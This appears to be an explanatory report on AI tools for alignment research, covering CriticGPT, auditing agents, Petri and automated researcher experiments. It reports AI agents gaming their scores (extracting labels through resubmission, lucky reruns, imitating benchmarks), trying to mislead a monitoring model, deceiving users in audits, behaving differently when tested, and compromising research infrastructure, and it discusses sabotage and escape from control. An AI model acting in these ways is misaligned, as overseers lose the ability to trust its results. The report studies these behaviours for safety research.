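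The comparison with ChatGPT mostly favours special training. McAleese and colleagues used a simple extrapolation to estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT without the search procedure on inserted bugs, the type CriticGPT had trained on. On naturally occurring bugs, the same version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than the ChatGPT used in production, which had received more training. CriticGPT had learned to ignore kinds of error that contractors seldom inserted. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was more thorough and more accurate. A critic trained without any inserted bugs did much worse.

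CriticGPT also found problems outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The second person had also just read an argument that the answer was bad.

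One experiment directly measured whether reviewers reached the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic model did not significantly help them. OpenAI had generated many solutions to each problem to find one that worked, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique couldn't match that effort. So the experiments show that CriticGPT helped people write better reviews of short programs, but not that it helped them with problems near the limit of the model's own ability.

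CriticGPT also shows that a tool can be built for alignment research without clearly benefiting it more than other work. OpenAI had it critique code partly because a future alignment research assistant would write a lot of code, but also because less buggy code is useful to everyone. General models now review code routinely, as Claude does with code changes at Anthropic.

### Agents that audit other models

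A critic reads a single answer, but finding out whether a model lies to customers when nothing suggests it is being monitored requires someone to invent a situation, talk to the model, respond to its replies and read the transcript. This is slow, and the people doing it can't tell how much they have missed.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents for auditing models. Anthropic tested them on models in which researchers had planted a problem, so it could count how often the agents found it.

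The *investigator* agent had to discover a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

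The scaffold produced that improvement, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and ten would do so 75% of the time. A rate of 42% from many parallel runs suggests that the investigators tended to fail on the same occasions, or that the agent combining their findings missed some correct answers.

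The *evaluation agent* builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. These results are consistent with Cotton-Barratt's point that designing a measure is often the hardest part, because the researcher had already chosen the behaviour to measure and Anthropic had a model known to show it.

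The *red-teaming agent* searches for anything worrying in a model by holding hundreds of conversations with it, without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In the process it produced many suspicious transcripts, and most of their value depended on a person reading them, so some of the work moved from holding conversations to reviewing them.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. It developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal puzzle that it used as a test, which may have inflated the result. Implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps them may not help people. The interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to solving the puzzle, which is some of the best evidence in this area that such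 tools are useful at all.

### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, a related tool that anyone can use. It is a scaffold in which general-purpose models fill two roles, an *auditor* that questions the model under test and a *judge* that scores the conversation. The researcher supplies *seed instructions*, which describe in ordinary English what to try.

The researcher with the shop could write a seed about a customer who asks whether a kettle holds enough for eight cups. The auditor would write the background instructions for the sales assistant and invent a product database. When the assistant looked up the kettle, the auditor would make up the reply, say 1.2 litres. If the assistant then told the customer the truth, the auditor could roll the conversation back and try again, this time mentioning a sales bonus. Anthropic also lets the auditor write the start of the model's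 reply and see how the model continues it.

The judge first picks out quotations from the transcript, then scores it on 36 dimensions, such as "user deception". Anthropic found that the judge invented fewer details when it had to quote first.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each tested model took part in 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Newer models have replaced all of these. Nobody knew in advance which problems the 14 models had, so the results include no detection rate. The closest figure to one is the earlier red-teaming agent's seven out of ten.

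Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or pressed a model until it misbehaved. In a test of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?", which instead tested whether they would follow a hint. Anthropic reduced these faults by repeatedly rewriting the auditor's instructions, but the revised instructions did not work perfectly with other companies' models. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model it was testing in about 10% of conversations and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%.

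The judges were imperfect too. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to favour OpenAI's models, rating them as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give the lowest or highest score. Averaging over five judges reduces such biases, but a researcher who uses one judge gets that judge's full bias, as do studies that use Petri's scores to measure the success of automated researchers.

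A model may also notice that it is talking to an auditor. The auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats with AI, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Some conversations contained dates from before the tested model's training had ended. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic thinks this slightly lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behaviour. Rolling back conversations raises scores, because the auditor can retry to find bad behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often it happens. Anthropic therefore warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

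Petri seems to save a great deal of time. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. That comparison overstates the time saved on a new experiment, because Anthropic already knew from the first attempt how to build it. Petri helps less with coming up with ideas. Anthropic found its models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that their agent kept repeating its research ideas.

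According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a newer version that has more than 170 seeds and was developed with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

### How much adaptation each case needed

Only CriticGPT required training a model specifically for the job. The others used general models and put the effort into instructions, software and examples.

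| Instrument | Special training | What people added | Main check on its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a grader (2023) | No | Rubrics and sets of requests | Behaviour of the finished model |
| Rule-based rewards (2024) | No | Separate statements, worked examples, fitted weights | 518 hand-labelled answers |
| GPT-4 on neurons (2023) | No | Prompts and a scoring procedure | Real activations, then the tests by Huang and colleagues |
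| CriticGPT (2024) | Yes | Inserted bugs, rankings and a search procedure | Inserted and naturally occurring bugs |
| Auditing agents (2025) | No | Tools, instructions and parallel runs | Implanted goals and behaviours |
| Petri (2025) | No | Seeds, tools, instructions and scoring dimensions | Manual reading and comparison between judges |

CriticGPT's training produced a clear gain over the general model, but that gain was tied to a particular version of GPT-4. When a much better general model appears, the developer has to train a new critic or check whether it still needs one. A scaffold such as Petri is easier to transfer to a new model. Users can make a new model the auditor on the day of its release, although Gemini's confusion shows that they should read some transcripts before trusting it.

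None of the other projects made as direct a comparison. For example, nobody has reported how a model trained specifically as an auditor compares with a general model inside Petri. The rise from 13% to 42% compares two ways of using the same kind of agent, so it can't show whether special training would have done more.

For the researcher with the shop, a general model with a good rubric is probably the sensible place to start, since she can try it in an afternoon. Finding out whether it works takes more work. To test their methods, Mu and colleagues labeled hundreds of answers, OpenAI's contractors hid bugs in code, and Anthropic trained models with secret goals. She would have to do something similar, perhaps by writing 50 soft lies and counting how many the grader catches.

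## Carrying out a whole research project

An automated alignment researcher is an agent that runs experiments and also decides what to try next. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with such agents, and in both the agents scored higher than people had. In a third experiment, led by researchers at Princeton, agents worked on research questions with no score, and experts rejected the agents' papers.

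### The loop and what people supply

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on ten alignment failures, shows how the loop works. Each run dealt with one failure, such as deception:

1. Four "librarian" agents search the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Each of five research agents reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, then chooses a method to try.
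3. The agent writes a short paper describing the method. The system freezes the text before any results arrive, so the agent can't change its reasoning afterwards.
4. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip used in data centres.
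6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the score and code to a forum that the others can read.
7. The agent begins a fresh session with notes on what it has tried, and returns to step 2.

A run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop improving.

People supply the question, the model to train, the computing budget, the rules and, most importantly, the measure of success. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 test items and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They left out benchmarks on which the target model already scored above 0.9, because there was little left to improve, or below 0.05, because the model might lack the ability to do the task. If the researcher with the simulated shop wanted agents to find a training method for honest sales assistants, she would have to do similar work on her lie-counting grader before starting the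 loop.

### A weak model supervising a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small version of this problem. A weak model with half a billion parameters labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model with four billion parameters learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the stronger model better than the weak one, ideally as good as if it had learned from correct labels.

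The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (best possible performance − teacher's performance)

Here the best possible performance is that of the same student trained on correct labels. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

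Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the invented example, those scores would correspond to students that are right 64.6% and 79.4% of the time. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

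The comparison favours the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for seven days would put in 112 hours, and these two were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, some of the agents' methods were simple enough that a person might have thought of them. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate.

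Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents did best when people gave each one a different but vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse, whether it was a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing or a list of specific ideas Claude had generated in advance.

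Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called proposing research directions the only meaningful role people played in this experiment. That undervalues their work on the measure. Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into removing shortcuts from the data, and the agents found more anyway:

- In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
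- In the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs and read off the answer.
- Agents trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring system. An agent could submit its predictions twice with a single answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right.

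None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Even without cheating, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same data that produced the final figure. Results on other data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the lower score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

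Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the research write-up, it had scored 0.78. So nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 works at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and they tried only one simple way of drawing it. They also observe that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

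### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in August. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to improve small target models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents never saw the test examples.

For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

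The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve scores on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

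The agents did not need to be very original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers that had not flattered the user, which builds on published work. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard technique.

#### The human comparison

The human baseline came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human ideas.

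Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

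Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. Comparing the agents' best methods with an average for people makes the difference look even larger. Anthropic also states that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human one, which suggests that the best person closed about two-thirds of the gap.

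The agents' cost advantage is easier to accept. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

The agents did no better in the 30 runs that started from human ideas than in the 30 where they chose their own direction. In April, vague directions had helped a great deal, but the August agents already had a shared literature survey in which they could read the human researchers' published work. The result therefore doesn't show that human ideas were useless to them.

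#### Two titles for one study

The study exists in two versions, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The first title is narrower, since it covers only failures that people already know how to measure. The abstract of that version also states that the methods "largely" preserve the models' general abilities, while the abstract of the "Reliably" PDF omits "largely".

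Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, and the check caught only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Their appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though no single drop was large enough to fail the check. By chance alone, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is higher because the ten results share test questions and some starting models, but the methods probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

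#### A weaker Claude training a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

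This is closer to what an AI company would want from an automated alignment researcher than training a small open model is. But the agent chose among its solutions using the same Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, so the result has no independent test. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure, but the comparison is poor because Anthropic's procedure has to prepare a model for public use, while the agent worked on ten behaviours that it knew the audit would measure.

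#### Cheating

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

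The 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on the agents' habit of writing down what they were doing. For example, one agent described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might do more damage.

### Research questions without a score

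*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on a different type of problem. The agents were given the main questions from two papers that were under review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper without seeing the original, and researchers from the original projects then reviewed the result.

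Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra credit for GPUs. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair one fault in the scaffold, but the agents solved the other technical problems themselves. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

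The agents made poor decisions about how to pursue those hypotheses, testing them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and giving up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design offered no advantage. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that no method could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

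The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. The reviews mixed serious faults with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

A repeat of the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold gave similar results. This time the agent used up its model budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

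Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the original authors had worked for months. But the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time would not necessarily have fixed.

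### What differs between the tasks

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Raise one score | Raise several scores | Answer an open question |
| Feedback | Score on request | Score for each method | AI reviews of drafts |
| Training time per attempt | Under two hours | About 30 minutes | No fixed length |
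| Result | 0.97 against 0.23 | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Two papers rejected |

The July and August experiments used the same model, so a difference in the model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed.

The score probably explains much of it. Chen's agents could recover from poor choices, because an agent that pursued a bad method lost half an hour and then saw a low number on the leaderboard. When an agent in the July experiment dismissed a good hypothesis after a weak test, it had no sign that the test was to blame. The agents would have needed to recognise a badly designed experiment for themselves, which was what they were worst at.

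The standards also differed. Chen's agents had to improve on an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to convince experts that they had learned something new. Nobody asked experts whether the short papers by Chen's agents deserved publication. Chen and colleagues also built a scaffold for this kind of search and ran five agents in parallel, whereas Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose software.

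These results fit Cotton-Barratt's expectation that agents could automate much of empirical alignment research while people still design the measures. But a benchmark isn't enough if each attempt takes a long time. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If testing one method took three days, five agents could try only ten methods in six days, so they would have to choose much more carefully which ones to test.

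### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that alignment research is much easier to review than to produce. Leike defended this assumption with examples from other fields. It is easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, and spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level. He thought the same was true of research. If so, people could supervise an automated researcher even if it was better at research than they were.

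John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people's own understanding of alignment limits what they can achieve by outsourcing the research. Someone who doesn't understand a problem may ask for the wrong thing and then fail to notice that the answer is bad. On this view, people have to do much alignment research themselves before they can usefully delegate it.

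The two arguments apply to different situations. Leike's smartphone buyer can use both phones for a week and see which battery runs out first. A buyer who wants a phone that will never leak private data can't learn much from a week of use and would need some knowledge of security to choose well. In the same way, the researcher with the shop can easily see whether a new training method lowers her count of lies. Deciding whether that count measures honesty is much harder, and she may have to study the problem almost as deeply as the agent did.

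Leike distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues use his terms in their argument about automation. A crisp task has an answer that experts can check and agree on, such as a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria but may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can say whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

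Carlsmith treats poor evaluation as one of several ways automation could fail. AI systems might also deliberately do worse work on alignment than on other research, or use the abilities that make them good researchers to escape human control. They may also become useful too late, or get too little time and computing power. Better evaluation would make people more likely to notice sabotage, but it would do little about a shortage of time.

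#### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Developers eventually have to combine all their evidence into a judgement about whether the next model is safe to deploy. They can't test this directly by putting the model somewhere it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much these reveal.

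Many of these judgements are hard for people too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors could be harder to find in research done by AI. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is being tested. Agents could also produce more papers than people can read, or eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

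Even correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is secretly scheming. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the studies provide no evidence either way, and their results would not expose the mistake. Taking that chance into account, the risk is about 10% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%), roughly 100 times higher than if the studies were independent. Agents that run on the same model are particularly likely to share assumptions.

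Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, since an error might be discovered only after somebody deploys a dangerous system. Their argument is strongest for the final decision to deploy. Plenty of alignment research gets safe feedback before that point, as when the second-best method from April failed on code.

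#### Evidence from the experiments

The April experiment partly supports Leike's view. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than it would have taken to propose them. But they relied mostly on the score to sort the solutions, and they had worked hard beforehand to make it trustworthy. They still failed to foresee how the agents would game it. For tasks like this, much of the work of evaluation comes before the research starts, and a fair comparison between evaluating and proposing solutions has to include that work. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

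In the August study, the check on general abilities gave each method a clear pass or fail, but the result depended on judgments about how large a loss to tolerate and how many questions to ask. All ten chosen methods passed, yet they all followed instructions less well on the test. A reader who saw only that the methods had passed would be too confident in them.

Kirgis and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. The human reviewers confidently rejected the papers, and the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, so bad research was fairly easy to recognise. But the human reviewers had already spent months answering the same questions, which is the kind of preparation Wentworth thinks evaluators need. Kirgis and colleagues chose them for that reason, so we can't tell from the experiment how well less prepared reviewers would have done. Because neither paper was good, it is also unclear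 whether the AI reviewers could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper.

Human reviewers also judge human-written research unreliably. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Si and colleagues found similar disagreement over research ideas. Adding reviewers can average out random disagreement, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that nearly all reviewers make, which more reviewers can't correct.

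No experiment here measured how often reviewers accept alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose one in which some people use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and others use an agent to help find them. The researcher with the shop could try a small version by taking 20 reports of experiments like hers and secretly replacing the grader in ten of them with one that misses soft lies. She could then ask colleagues which reports to trust, and time how long they take. If they spotted most of the bad reports in much less time than the experiments took, that would support Leike's assumption for this kind of research. If they trusted most of the bad reports, using more agents would only give her more results she couldn't rely on.

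## How laboratories have described and assessed their releases since 2023

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a launch post for customers and a system card, which reports the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A researcher who wants to know whether the new model would help with alignment research has to piece the answer together from documents with other purposes. She may find four kinds of evidence:

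- A *statement of intent*: the company hopes to use this model, or a later one, for alignment research.
- A *report of internal use*: its staff already do.
- A *measured ability*: the model got a certain score on a certain task.
- An *outside test*: somebody who doesn't work for the company measured the model or reviewed the company's argument.

If a laboratory accurately reports using a model internally, the model passes the use test. Showing uplift requires a measured comparison. Outside tests are more independent, but evaluators often designed them to check whether a model was dangerous, and finding that a model is harmless doesn't show that it is helpful.

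### GPT-4 and the "second phase"

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it was using the model to help people evaluate AI outputs, "starting the second phase in our alignment strategy". The strategy was presumably its August 2022 plan, whose second step was training models to help human evaluators. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4 was doing alignment research by itself.

The launch page includes many measurements of GPT-4's performance on other tasks. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and in 24 of 26 languages it beat GPT-3.5's English score on a multiple-choice test. But OpenAI didn't report how many people had used GPT-4 to help with evaluation, what they had checked, or whether they did better than people working alone. The closest thing to evidence is OpenAI's remark that, when using its software for running benchmarks, it had found GPT-4 "surprisingly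 capable of checking its own work".

In its 2022 plan, OpenAI reported that critical comments from a model that predated GPT-4 increased the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average, even when people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. The company also warned that an AI assistant could amplify its own subtle biases when it helped with evaluation. OpenAI reported a comparable measurement for CriticGPT 15 months after GPT-4's launch.

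Leike's account from the summer of 2023 was more modest than the launch page. He wrote that language models hadn't been good enough to do much in this line of research except write critiques, and that OpenAI had tried a little in the early days of GPT-4. The second phase had probably started on a small scale.

### The promise of access

In 2022, OpenAI promised to share a useful model with outside alignment researchers. When it launched GPT-4, it invited people who studied alignment, or AI's effects on society, to apply for subsidised access. Everyone else could join a waiting list and pay the full price of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens.

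The subsidy could make a difference to a small project. Suppose the researcher with the simulated shop wanted GPT-4 to grade 10,000 replies, using 1,000 tokens of rubric and conversation and 50 tokens of verdict for each. This would cost $330 at full price, and she would pay again each time she changed the rubric. Under the standard limit of 40,000 tokens a minute, the grading would take nearly four and a half hours.

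This only partly kept the promise. OpenAI offered researchers the finished assistant at a lower price, and the launch page doesn't mention access to the base model, which the supporters of cyborgism wanted. OpenAI also didn't say whether it considered GPT-4 the useful model it had promised. An applicant might have wanted GPT-4 to help with research or to study the model itself.

More recently, laboratories have given the deepest access to outside evaluators so that they can test the models. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its usual restrictions, along with its raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This access is very useful for studying Sol, but it doesn't give other researchers a better assistant.

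### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a much larger goal. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. OpenAI would then give it vast amounts of computing power and have it work on aligning superintelligence. The plan for aligning the first such researcher had three steps:

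1. Find a way to train a model on tasks that people can't easily evaluate. Other AI systems would help with the evaluation, and the team would study how the training carried over to tasks that nobody supervised.
2. Check the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether it caught the worst problems.

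Anthropic later did something similar to the last step of OpenAI's plan when it used auditing agents to look for goals that researchers had planted in a model. But in 2023 the plan was only a statement of intent. One critic worried that if it failed, OpenAI would have a system about as capable as a human researcher and no way to align it. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, with most of the plan's four years left.

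OpenAI's current goal is broader. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research "intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

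In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and now it plans to build a general AI researcher that it could also use for alignment. Using it for alignment is plausible for empirical work, which requires many of the same skills as other AI research. OpenAI's statement leaves open how much of the system's time would go to alignment, and its figures on staff use don't separate alignment from other research. The company warned that it couldn't assume alignment would progress as quickly as capabilities.

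One figure in the announcement concerns safety work. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From then until 6 August, more than half of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on its newest class of models, Astra, went to runs meant mainly to test safety and security improvements. That share is large, but it covers less than three weeks after an incident, and testing safeguards is only one kind of safety work.

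The announcement also reports that OpenAI imposed further security restrictions on Astra on 7 August. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concluded that computing power naturally moves to other uses when it introduces new controls. If so, an automated researcher that can work on alignment won't necessarily be used for it, because other teams will want to use it for their own experiments.

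At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post on the dangers of faster AI progress, Kahn reported. Pachocki called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### What the record shows for each release

Recent system cards cover alignment at length, but mostly the alignment of the model they describe. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lists investigations of the model's reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the developer didn't intend), its ability to sabotage work, and its awareness of being tested. A model could do well in these investigations and still be a poor research assistant.

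Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 as a tool during the same release. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who was concerned that Anthropic had used the model to debug its own evaluation software because of time pressure. Wildeford also objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. Debugging with the model passes the use test and is direct alignment work in Cotton-Barratt's sense, but it could let the model affect its own results, even without intending to cheat. For example, a bug fix might make the software skip the long replies in which the model misbehaves most.

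METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several parts of the argument weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but this is little evidence about unintentional mistakes in evaluation code.

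METR, an outside evaluator, had found AI useful in a similar role in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of the model cheating. Before GPT-5's release, METR had examined whether the model could automate AI research, survive and spread on its own, or sabotage AI development. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

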